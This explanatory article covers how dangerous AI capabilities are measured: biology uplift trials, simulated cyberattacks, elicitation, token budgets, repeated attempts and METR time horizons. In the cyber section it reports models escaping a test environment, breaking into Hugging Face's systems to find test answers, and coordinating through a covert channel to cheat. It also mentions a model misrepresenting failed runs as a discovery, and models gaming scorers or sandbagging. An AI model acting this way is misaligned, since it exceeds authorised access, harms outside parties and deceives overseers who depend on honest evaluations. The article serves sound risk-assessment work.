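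With only nine people completing the core tasks, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore want researchers who find no significant difference to run an equivalence test, in which they decide in advance how much uplift would be worrying and call the result reassuring only if the data rule out that much. The estimate for a typical task is reassuring if the worrying level is fivefold, a figure Vaccaro and colleagues use as an example, but not if it is twofold.

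Small gains can also multiply. A 1.4-fold uplift at each of five independent steps would make completing the whole path more than five times as likely. The trial showed no sign of this effect, since the same statistical model estimated an uplift of about 1.3-fold for the three core tasks together. But that estimate is just as uncertain.

Models with expert-level scores on written tests helped novices little, partly because of who asks the questions. Experts write the test questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. In one task, the AI group submitted its first orders sooner but got them right no more often, because the models often suggested the wrong genetic sequences and materials. Some skills are also easier to learn by watching, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Poor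 use of the models may be another reason, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. But participants who used the models more were not more successful, at least in growing cells.

The trial measured the average effect on volunteers, mostly undergraduates. A would-be attacker might be more persistent or more skilled. But the volunteers had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials, a step that could stop an attacker altogether. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. The result also covers only models from mid-2025.

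Brent and McKelvey reach a much more worrying conclusion in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025). They argue that safety assessments put too much weight on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people supposedly cannot learn from written instructions. One of their examples is a terrorist who carried out complex chemistry to build an explosive. They also questioned three models from 2024 and report that all three gave accurate guidance on recovering a live, dangerous virus.

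The trial partly supports Brent and McKelvey. Experts had expected novices to struggle with growing cells because the work seemed to depend on tacit knowledge, yet more than half of the group without AI succeeded. But very few people completed all the core tasks, with or without AI. Brent and McKelvey show that models could give good instructions, but not that a novice could follow them to the end, and the trial suggests that most could not.

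A trial with novices can't measure how much AI helps experts, which may be quite different. CSIS describes research published in 2026 in which scientists used AI to design thousands of genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300, and 16 worked. These scientists already had the laboratory, the training and specially adapted models, so AI could help with the part they still found hard.

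### Cyberattacks in simulated and real networks

Cyber tests can resemble the feared event more closely, because an attack on a simulated network uses much the same software and methods as an attack on a real one. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, gives results for two simulated company networks. A newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on one of them, The Last Ones, in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to complete the other, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

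Both networks were small and undefended, and the model started with access to them. AISI's test left out two steps that a real attacker would face, getting in and evading the defenders. Suppose, for illustration, that a model could get into 20% of real networks and evade the defenders in 30% of those. A 60% success rate in the simulation would then correspond to 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.3, or 3.6%, in the real world. At that rate, an attacker who tried 1,000 networks would still succeed against about 36 of them.

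AISI said in May that its evidence did not show how these abilities would carry over to defended, real-world systems. The newest models have since broken into the better-defended Zero Energy network, but that network is also simulated.

Evidence about real systems came by accident. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models taking an internal cyber test had escaped from their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. According to OpenAI's preliminary account, the models exploited a previously unknown vulnerability, gave themselves greater access and moved from system to system. They searched for and found information that would help them cheat on the test. CSIS adds that other leading models have since escaped from controlled cyber tests.

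There were warning signs before the break-in. According to a timeline cited by CSIS, OpenAI had accidentally given models in training impossible tasks some weeks earlier, and the models used shared infrastructure to coordinate ways of cheating. OpenAI discovered this when the models' activity caused an outage. It fixed the immediate weaknesses and resumed training, but within days the models had rebuilt their communication channel, which they later used in the break-in.

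The Hugging Face case is evidence that AI can get into a working company's systems without step-by-step human direction, and it is better evidence than any simulation. But it is weak evidence of a trend. Nobody knows how many similar opportunities models had and did not take, so researchers can't calculate a success rate to compare with an earlier one. Stealing test answers is also very different from causing a catastrophe. The incident also exposes a weakness in the tests, since a model that steals the answers gets a score that no longer measures the ability being tested.

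Hugging Face used AI in its response to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days. A test that covers only models used for attacks would measure how much AI helps attackers but not how much it helps defenders.

### Why clean tasks can overstate ability

Most AI tests consist of tasks with clear instructions and answers that a computer can score. Such tests are cheap and easy to repeat, but much real work isn't like that. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on its own staff's work instead. In November 2026, Kelly Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on Epoch's general index of AI capabilities.

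In an October round of the same project, six slightly older models each received 11 tasks, such as designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). They had roughly the information a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task without human help. The two best models met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, still count that as failure, because a manager would have rejected or sent back the work on every task.

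The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that required judgment. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but set their computing budget too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models. An automatic scorer that checked only whether the experiment had run and produced a report could have missed the mistake.

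The same article gives reasons why test scores overstate how useful models are. Test designers prefer tasks that are easy to score, and they often set the difficulty to separate new models from old ones, without comparing either with people. Developers also sometimes train models for the tests.

An attacker, though, doesn't need work that Epoch would publish, because a person can correct a model's mistakes and one success after many failures may be enough. Correction and repeated attempts help most when success is obvious at once. A model trying to break into a computer can check whether it has got in and, if not, try something else. In a laboratory, a mistake may take days to show up, and a novice may never find out what went wrong. Clean, automatically scored tests are therefore likely to overstate ability more in biology than in cyberattacks.

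### Making a pass mean something

Dangerous-capability tests tend to be more informative when a system fails them. If a model can't answer basic biology questions even after testers have tried hard to help it succeed, it is probably not much use to a novice attacker. If it can, sceptics will say that the test measured only what anyone could look up. If testers then show that the model can correct faulty laboratory procedures, sceptics can reply that a novice wouldn't know what to ask it. Even if a laboratory trial finds that the model helps novices, the virus may have been easy to make, or the laboratory may have been better than any an attacker could use.

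Each of these objections is reasonable, but together they can delay a decision indefinitely. Developers keep building slightly harder tests while the models keep improving. A model could pass every existing test, and decision-makers could still be unconvinced that they should delay its release or pay for much stronger security.

One proposal is for testers and decision-makers to first agree on a result that would justify a costly precaution, and then build a test that could produce it. In biology, this might be a randomised trial in which non-experts try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish. Each person would have $50,000, three months and a basic workspace, and would have to find a method, buy the equipment and learn the skills. Half would have AI to guide them. Unlike the trial with 153 novices, this one would include obtaining materials and putting all the steps together.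 An expert could supervise for safety, and a trusted team could carry out the most sensitive steps separately.

Even with such a test, people would have to agree on what counts as a pass. A 5% success rate might be intolerable if thousands of people wanted to do harm, and less alarming if very few did. RAND's study gives some idea of how many people try. A database of 209,706 terrorist attacks over about 50 years includes only 36 with a biological weapon, and the median death toll of those 36 was zero. Almost all of that record predates capable AI, so it may be a poor guide to how many would try if success became more likely.

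The group without AI might also do well. That would be worrying, but the uplift from AI would be low, so restricting AI would do little to reduce the risk. Governments would do better to focus on another step, such as access to materials.

Human trials are also slow. The trial with 153 novices ended in August 2025, and its results came out the following February. OpenAI and Anthropic released new models before the participants had finished. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using past trials to work out how uplift rises with scores on ordinary tests. Developers could then estimate a new model's uplift from its scores and save human trials for spot checks and worrying cases. But there are few trials to learn from so far, and the biology results show that scores and uplift can be only loosely connected.

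A test hard enough to justify drastic action also gives a late warning, because a model that passes it may already be dangerous. Developers who use one still need easier tests of the steps along the same path, especially the current bottleneck, so that they can anticipate a pass and prepare for it.

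## Getting a system to show its full ability

Even a well-chosen test can understate what a model can do. Testers have to write the model's instructions, connect it to tools and decide how long it may run, and each of these choices affects the score. Elicitation means making these choices so that the model performs as well as it can. Testers who do it badly start their projection from too low a point, so the dates they calculate for future capabilities are too late.

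Small shortfalls in the set-up of a test compound. *Frontier Lag* (2026) gives an example with nine set-up choices. If each choice brings out 95% of the possible performance, the testers see only 63% of the system's ability (0.95⁹). At 90% each, they see 39%. This calculation assumes that the choices act independently, but in practice a good choice can partly make up for a poor one.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, treat a test result as a lower bound on a system's danger and calculate how far below the true level it is likely to be. In their model, a system never passes a test above its true level and may fail some tests below it. The estimate is the highest level at which it passes. If the tests detect ability at a constant rate r per unit of danger, the chance that the estimate is more than d units too low is e^(−rd), and the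 average shortfall is about 1/r. Only sensitive tests close to the system's true level reduce this shortfall, so adding easy tests doesn't help.

### Prompts, tools and scaffolds

Changing one setting can greatly affect how well a model scores. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,507 real security flaws from 188 software projects. For each flaw, the model gets the program's code and a description of the problem, and has to write an input that crashes the flawed version but not the repaired one. OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded 7.7% of the time in its ordinary mode and 22.0% with "thinking" switched on, which lets a model reason at length before it acts. Thinking helped Claude Sonnet 4 only slightly, so testers can't assume that what they learn from one model applies to another.

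The ability a system shows also depends on the tools it is given. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 3.5 could complete a simulated network attack only with a toolkit that handled the technical details. The later Sonnet 4.5 sometimes succeeded with only a basic command line. In that case, testing the older model with the toolkit gave an early view of what a newer model could do without it.

Starace's *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) compared three scaffolds on the same research tasks, which involve web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. The simplest scaffold has the model alternate between thinking and acting, another has it write a full plan first, and the third divides the work between a planner, an actor and a rater. On the harder tasks, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by 28 percentage points but GPT-5.5's by only 6. Starace had predicted that stronger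 models would depend less on their scaffolds, yet Opus, the strongest of the three Anthropic models, had the largest gap. The 28-point figure excludes runs that a software fault may have spoiled, and counting failed runs as wrong answers halves the gap to 14. The simplest scaffold also came with slightly different tools, which may explain part of the difference.

Good scaffolds take time to build, and testers don't spend the same time on every model. According to Starace, METR spent two to three weeks of engineers' time on scaffolds for two of the models it tested and less on the rest, and treats its published time horizons as lower bounds. Uneven effort can distort a trend, because a model with a better scaffold looks like a bigger advance than it is.

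AI can now do some of the work of getting a system to show its full ability. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) describes 72 runs in which a stronger model wrote a scaffold for a weaker one, mostly for puzzles about what other people believe or want. The weaker model's results improved substantially without retraining. It gained most where its mistakes were correctable, but it still could not do the hardest reasoning.

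### Computing budget

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Testers limit how many tokens a model can use per task to control costs and keep results comparable. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per task in its standard set of short cyber tasks, and says that this limit makes the results understate what leading models can do.

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, reports that models kept solving more tasks as their token budgets increased. They solved about 8% of the tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more, and the latest models scored higher still beyond 100 million. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' time horizon, at an 80% chance of success, from about 2 hours to about 14. A smaller budget also makes ability appear to grow more slowly.

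Capping the tokens a model can use hides the most worrying abilities first, because tasks that take people longer also take models more tokens. The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step attack, would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model that AISI tested could finish it on fewer than 30 million tokens. With a cap of 2.5 million, testers would have concluded that none of the models could finish it.

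More tokens bring diminishing returns. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each doubling of the token budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If a doubling adds 5 points, going from 2.5 million tokens to 40 million adds 20 points, and gaining another 20 requires 640 million. A single run of 50 million tokens still costs only about $10 on average, but testing becomes expensive because it requires many tasks and several runs of each. Low token limits understated the ability of older models less, because those models soon stopped benefiting from extra tokens.

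Extra computing helps much more on some tests than on others. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models far more tokens than usual on seven tests. The extra tokens added about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and about the same on Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert knowledge in many fields. They added only about 0.3 points on a test of software repairs and on HealthBench, a medical test. AISI suggests the gains are largest where a model can check its own work, for example by running code.

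If the score is still rising when the tokens run out, the result is only a lower bound on the system's ability. A score that has levelled off is better evidence of a limit, but only for that set-up. On The Last Ones, McFadyen and colleagues found that Claude Mythos Preview's score levelled off within 100 million tokens, with some runs still unfinished. A better scaffold might have raised that level.

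Testers also have to decide when to stop. The security company Irregular proposes dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. This cost per success is high when the budget is small, because few attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once most of the extra tokens go to hopeless runs. The budget at which it is lowest is a sensible one for estimating what an attack would normally cost. An attacker with one very valuable target would spend more, so testers looking for an upper bound should too.

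Many outside testers don't have the money or time to get a system to show its full ability. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some now get days instead of weeks with a new model before its release, and often share a single connection with strict usage limits.

### Repeated attempts

A model that fails once may succeed on another try, because its output is partly random. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

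1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a system has a p = 0.05 chance of success on each of k = 30 independent attempts, it has about a 79% chance of succeeding at least once. Even a low success rate can therefore matter, unless someone stops the system after its first attempt.

The same formula shows that p can be substantial even after many failures. If p were 10%, all 30 attempts would fail about 4% of the time, so after 30 straight failures p could still be as high as about 10% at 95% confidence. In general, p could be as high as about 3/k after k straight failures, so testers need about 300 to show that p is below 1%. At p = 10%, an attacker who also made 30 attempts would have a 96% chance of succeeding at least once.

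Published scores use different values of k, the number of attempts allowed per task. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collected results from about fifteen cyber tests, some of which allowed one attempt and others 8, 12 or 16. A model with a 5% chance of solving each task on any given attempt would score 5% with one attempt and 56% with 16.

Repetition usually adds less than the formula predicts, because tasks differ in difficulty. Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 found previously unknown flaws in 5% of software projects with one attempt and in just over 33% with thirty. The formula predicts 79% for thirty attempts. Possibly, the model has a 15% chance per attempt in a third of the projects and no chance in the rest. One attempt would then succeed in 5% of all projects on average, and thirty would succeed in about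 33%, nearly all of the projects where the model has a chance. Testers should therefore estimate p for each task separately.

Attempts can also affect one another. Defenders who notice a failed attack may block the next one, while an attacker who learns from a failure may do better.

Repeated attempts are most useful where success is easy to check, which is why Carlini defends counting the best of 30 attempts at finding software flaws. McFadyen and colleagues found that further attempts at Humanity's Last Exam raised scores by 25 percentage points when models were told whether each answer was correct, and by 9 when they weren't.

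Counting the best attempt can also overstate ability. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any answer was right. When they gave no feedback and counted only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most of the tests. On HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. *The Capability Frontier* warns that taking the best of several noisy runs overestimates ability.

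CyberGym scores show why it matters to keep the number of attempts constant. Carlini says that the best score was about 13% when Wang and colleagues wrote their paper, and that by November 2025 Sonnet 4.5 reached 66% when run thirty times. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 4.5 scored 28.9% with one attempt and a limit of $2 per flaw. So the newer model accounts for about 16 points of the rise, and the thirty attempts without that limit for about 38. A trend fitted to the 13% and the 66% would have greatly overestimated how fast models were improving.

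The higher figure was still informative, because thirty attempts at a flaw cost about $45, which a serious attacker could easily afford. It was also an early sign of what later models could do. Epoch AI judged in June 2026 that Mythos Preview had come close to the highest achievable score with a single attempt per flaw.

### Extra training and the version tested

Testers can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on examples of the task. Anyone with a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can do the same. If a developer plans to publish the weights, or if they might be stolen, a test without fine-tuning leaves out something an attacker could do.

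*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's policy that lists fine-tuning, prompt optimisation and teams of cooperating agents as forms of elicitation. Under the policy, testers match their effort to the resources of people who might misuse the model. This part of the policy scored 75% in the assessment, partly because the developer hadn't stated what resources it assumed those people would have.

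It can be hard to tell whether fine-tuning has revealed an ability or created one. The distinction matters little for misuse, because an attacker who could afford to do the same training could get the same ability either way.

One model name can cover several versions. AISI tested two checkpoints of Mythos Preview, which are copies saved at different stages of development, and got stronger results from the later one. Epoch AI found that confusion between versions had misled the public debate. Some people said Mythos Preview was no better at cyberattacks than GPT-5.5. That was roughly true of an early version, but the one Anthropic gave its partners in April 2026 was much stronger.

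Models may also recognise that they are being tested or perform below their ability, so a low score can understate what they can do even when the test is set up well.

### Rare behaviours among many users

Some dangerous outputs are too rare to appear in a test of practical size but will probably occur over millions of queries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast such outputs from a small sample. They start from a query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's response to it shows the behaviour. If a million queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour, the chance that at least one does is about 63%.

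Much of the risk often comes from the few most dangerous queries. Jones and colleagues therefore forecast Q(n), the level of p that only one query in n reaches. It is roughly the worst p to expect among n queries. They proceed as follows:

1. They measure p for every query in the sample. For a specific output, they can calculate p directly from the model without waiting for the output to occur.
2. They convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
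3. They fit a straight line, log(1/n) = aψ + b, to the ten highest scores, where 1/n is the share of queries that score at least ψ.
4. They extend the line to a larger n, read off ψ, and convert it back with Q(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. The line means that −log Q(n) shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a p of 10⁻⁸ and the worst in 1,000 has a p of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved, so the forecast is 10⁻² for the worst in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for the worst in 100,000. Testers might see nothing wrong in 1,000 queries and still forecast that the worst of 100,000 would produce the behaviour a tenth of the time.

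When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their misuse tests, the method underestimated the risk of the worst query 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to the whole sample. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they give false reassurance. The method also worked on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, though a model's choice between written options may not match what it would do in practice.

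A line fitted to ten points depends heavily on which queries the sample happens to include. The method also assumes that future queries will resemble the sample, but attackers adapt their queries to the model. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for up to about a thousand times as many queries as the sample contained, and real use can involve far more.

### Gains after release

A released model can become more capable without any retraining of the base model. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call such improvements "non-model gains" and describe three kinds:

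- **Inference gain** comes from spending more computing on each task. One such technique brought a small, freely available model level with larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini.
- **Systems gain** comes from tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning for a narrow purpose. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, was the first agent of its kind to discover an unknown software vulnerability.
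- **Asset gain** comes from something that the testers didn't have, such as classified data about software flaws.

They expect further gains from putting models in robots, from models that keep learning during use, and from interactions among many AI systems.

Improving a system without changing its model costs far less than training a new model, and a scaffold can spread freely once people know how to build it. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for use in attacks. Falling computing prices add to these gains. If the price falls tenfold, the money that bought 30 attempts buys 300. For a task that succeeds in 1% of attempts, that raises the chance of at least one success from 26% to 95% with the same model.

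Goemans and colleagues conclude that the absolute limit of a model's ability is becoming too hard to find. Developers can instead ask what a person or group with given resources could get the model to do in a given time. A claim that a model "can't" do something then has to specify a budget and a date, and testers have to check it again as prices fall and scaffolds improve. Goemans and colleagues accept that the base model may remain the main constraint, and they want this approach to supplement tests of new models, not replace them. Scaffolds had little effect on GPT-5.5 in Starace's experiment, which also suggests that the gain from the system built around a model may sometimes be small.

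### When a failure means inability

These questions help to judge whether a model that failed a test really lacks the ability:

- **Which version did the testers use?** An early checkpoint may be much weaker than the released model, and a version that refuses dangerous requests reveals little about what it could do.
- **Why did it fail?** A refusal, a broken tool or an exhausted budget is a problem with the test. A model that understood the task, had what it needed and still took a hopeless approach is better evidence of inability.
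- **Did it have extended reasoning and suitable tools?** A skilled person's usual tools are a reasonable minimum.
- **How much work went into the scaffold?** Several scaffolds and weeks of tuning are much more convincing than one default set-up.
- **Had the score levelled off?** Testers should publish results for several budgets, including one well above the usual cap.
- **How many attempts did it get at each task?** The rule of 3/k gives the success rate that the failures still allow.
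- **Could anyone tell a success from a failure?** If so, an attacker can keep trying, and a low success rate per attempt is little comfort.
- **Did the testers fine-tune it?** They should have done so if the people they are worried about could.
- **Who has more resources, the testers or those people?** A small team with a few days of access can't rule out what a government could achieve.
- **How old is the result?** Cheaper computing or a better scaffold may have overturned it since.

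## Measuring ability on a scale that can be projected

Once testers have measured one model fairly, they can compare it with earlier models to work out how fast the ability is growing. For that they need a scale on which growth can continue. Most AI tests report the percentage of tasks a model solves, which is a poor scale for projection.

### Why percentages extrapolate badly

If three successive models score 40%, 60% and 80% on a test, a straight line puts the next one at 100% and the one after that at 120%, which is impossible. Leading models have already reached the top of several tests. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. Researchers call a test saturated when systems score so high that it no longer measures their ability. Two models that both score 100% on such a test could still differ greatly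 in ability.

Even below the ceiling, equal gains in points do not mean equal gains in ability, because the number of points gained depends on how many tasks of each difficulty the test contains. Designers usually replace a saturated test with a harder one, but then the old and new scores have no common scale. This was the problem with AISI's simulated networks.

The family with the puppy would have this problem if they recorded only the share of hurdles it cleared. Once it had cleared them all, the record would stay at 100% even if the puppy learned to jump higher. Height in centimetres is a better measure because it has no upper limit and also applies to the fence. METR's time horizon is a similar measure for AI systems, based on task length instead of hurdle height.

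*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure as the time people typically take on tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In a post about the paper, METR explains that task length is sensible to measure because AI agents seem to fail more often at stringing many actions together than at any single step, and because the time a human expert needs strongly predicts whether a model will succeed.

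### From timed experts to a time horizon

METR measures a model's time horizon in five steps:

1. Testers assemble tasks of many different lengths. The set that METR adopted in January 2026 has 228, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. Each task is self-contained, and a program can score the result.
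2. Skilled professionals do the tasks against the clock, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so one hour and four hours average to two hours. If there are no reliable times, an expert estimates the length.
3. The testers choose a scaffold on a small set of practice tasks, then run the model six times on each task in the main set. Reviewers check for runs in which the model tricked the scoring program, and for signs that it had too few tokens.
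4. The testers fit a curve that gives the model's chance of success on a task of any length.
5. They read off the lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

The curve in the fourth step is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(log₂ H − log₂ t))),

where t is the length of the task, H is the 50% time horizon and b is the slope. At t = H the exponent is zero, so P is one half. The curve has the same shape as the standard model of capability, with log₂ H as the system's ability and log₂ t as the difficulty of the task. Because of the logarithms, only the ratio of H to t matters. Going from a one-hour task to a two-hour task lowers the odds of success by the same factor as going from 10 hours to 20.

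Rearranging the formula gives the length of task that a model completes with any probability p:

t = H × 2^(−ln(p / (1 − p)) / b).

For p = 80%, ln(p / (1 − p)) is ln 4, or about 1.386. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, makes a good worked example. METR put its 50% time horizon at 137 minutes, and tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives the 80% figure from METR's report as 25 minutes. The slope is therefore

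b = 1.386 / log₂(137 / 25) ≈ 0.56.

With this slope, each doubling of a task's length divides the odds of success by about 1.8. GPT-5 would have a 66% chance on a one-hour task and a 27% chance on an eight-hour one. The formula gives a 99% time horizon of about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% time horizons because estimating them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could badly distort the result.

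The formula also shows how percentage scores can make steady growth look like a slowdown. Suppose every task in a test takes an expert two hours, and the time horizon doubles with each new model, from 2 hours to 4, 8, 16 and 32. With GPT-5's slope, the scores would be 50%, 64%, 75%, 84% and 90%.

Forecasters have to choose which success rate matters for the harm they are worried about. A low rate can be enough for an attacker who can keep trying, but not for one who can't tell when an attempt has failed. For GPT-5, the 80% time horizon was about two and a half doublings shorter than the 50% one. If time horizons double every seven months, using the 80% horizon instead of the 50% one makes the forecast date about 17 months later.

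METR fits the curve by finding the values of H and b that make the observed successes and failures most probable. Some tasks are variations on one another, so METR weights each task in a family of n by 1/√n. A family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones. To estimate uncertainty, METR redraws the task families, tasks and attempts at random many times, refits the curve each time, and reports the range that contains 95% of the results.

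The term "time horizon" is easy to misunderstand. A two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long the model works. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Solving 1,000 separate one-hour problems also doesn't give a model a 1,000-hour time horizon, because each is still a one-hour task.

A model's chance of success can vary widely among tasks at its 50% time horizon. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that this pattern is general. When an AI system attempted the same task several times, the results were all successes or all failures in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent.

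### From several models to a trend

To get a trend, METR plots log₂ H against each leading model's release date and fits a straight line. The line's slope is the number of doublings per month, and its inverse is the doubling time d. A model released m months after one with time horizon H should then have a time horizon of

H × 2^(m/d).

A straight line on this chart represents exponential growth. METR also tried a linear trend and a hyperbolic one, which reaches infinity on a particular date. For models released from 2019 to March 2025, the exponential fitted much better than either. The data are also consistent with an S-shaped curve that levels off later, because the early part of such a curve looks exponential. METR says that small differences in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling, so the trend can't be used to predict where growth might stop.

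The doubling time depends on the period measured and the tasks used. In March 2025, METR found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, expanded the task set from 170 to 228 and increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. Over the whole period, the doubling time was still 196 days. For models since 2023, it was 131 days with the new tasks, compared with 165 with the old ones. For models since 2024, it was 89 days, compared with 109.

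The new tasks also changed the estimates for individual models. GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Raising the later points and lowering the earlier ones made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, about 13 months after GPT-5. The table shows the formula's results for that release date, using different doubling times and both estimates for GPT-5.

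| Doubling time | Models it was fitted to | Starting from 137 minutes | Starting from 214 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2019 to early 2025 | 8 hours | 13 hours |
| 4.3 months | since 2023, as of January 2026 | 19 hours | 29 hours |
| 3.6 months | METR's November 2026 update | 28 hours | 44 hours |
| 2.9 months | since 2024, as of January 2026 | 51 hours | 80 hours |

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, tested public models on abilities that could speed up AI research. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, gives the result for GPT-6 Astra as about a working week and the doubling time as roughly 3.6 months. The long-run trend of doubling every seven months predicted only 8 hours, about a fifth of the measured figure if a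 working week is 40 hours.

The 3.6-month trend comes closest, at 44 hours, but METR fitted it after the models it describes had appeared, so it doesn't count as a successful forecast. When GPT-5 came out, forecasters had to work with longer doubling times. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically. The shortest of these would have predicted about 17 hours. A forecaster who chose METR's shortest doubling time in January 2026 would have overshot instead.

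METR added much longer tasks in November, so its estimates for GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra also come from different tests. GPT-5's time horizon is 137 minutes or 214 minutes, depending on the test. To reach 40 hours in 13 months, the time horizon must have doubled every 3.1 months from the lower starting point, or every 3.7 months from the higher one.

### How far off an estimate can be

Long tasks are expensive to make and to time. METR's January set had 31 tasks that took eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only 5 of them and estimated the other 26. No task was longer than 30 hours. This shortage became a problem as soon as models began to complete most of the set. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66. Its upper end is more than twice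 the length of the longest task. At a doubling time of 4.3 months, the interval spans almost 16 months of progress.

By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. Even if it had tested GPT-6 Astra on them, it could not have distinguished a 19-hour time horizon from a 28-hour one. Longer tasks make it possible to measure longer time horizons, but only until models can do those tasks too.

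With so few long tasks, a handful can change the result. In an analysis from March 2026, METR recalculated Opus 4.6's time horizon without the roughly 15% of tasks that were public, and the estimate fell from about 12 hours to just over 7. Training on public tasks can inflate a model's score, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. Nearly all of the difference came from a small group of AI research tasks at which Opus 4.6 was unusually good, including one that it completed every time and its predecessor never had. METR considers the choice of tasks the main source of uncertainty, which is often a factor of two in either direction.

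The human times are noisy too. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. Among the longest tasks, these errors skew toward overestimates. Some tasks recorded as taking 20 hours really take 10, and are among the longest only because someone was slow or an expert guessed too high. This makes the best models look better than they are. METR's rough correction lowers their 50% time horizons by about 30%, though METR can't rule out anything from no reduction to 60%.

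There is also an error in the opposite direction. METR averages only successful human attempts, which underestimates the difficulty of tasks that some experts never finish. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) takes the failed attempts into account and finds that models' time horizons rise by 28% to 47%.

The doubling time is much more stable, and changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. If every time horizon is too long by the same factor c, every point on the logarithmic chart is too high by log₂ c, and the slope of the line stays the same. The error still shifts the date at which the line reaches a given level by d × log₂ c, where d is the doubling time. ErnestScribbler calculates that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change time horizons by a factor of 2.3. With a doubling time of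 4.3 months, the forecast would then be about five months too early or too late.

ErnestScribbler could not test one possible bias that would affect the slope. If METR gave its harder tasks to its stronger experts, the recorded times for those tasks are too short. Time horizons would then have grown faster than the chart shows.

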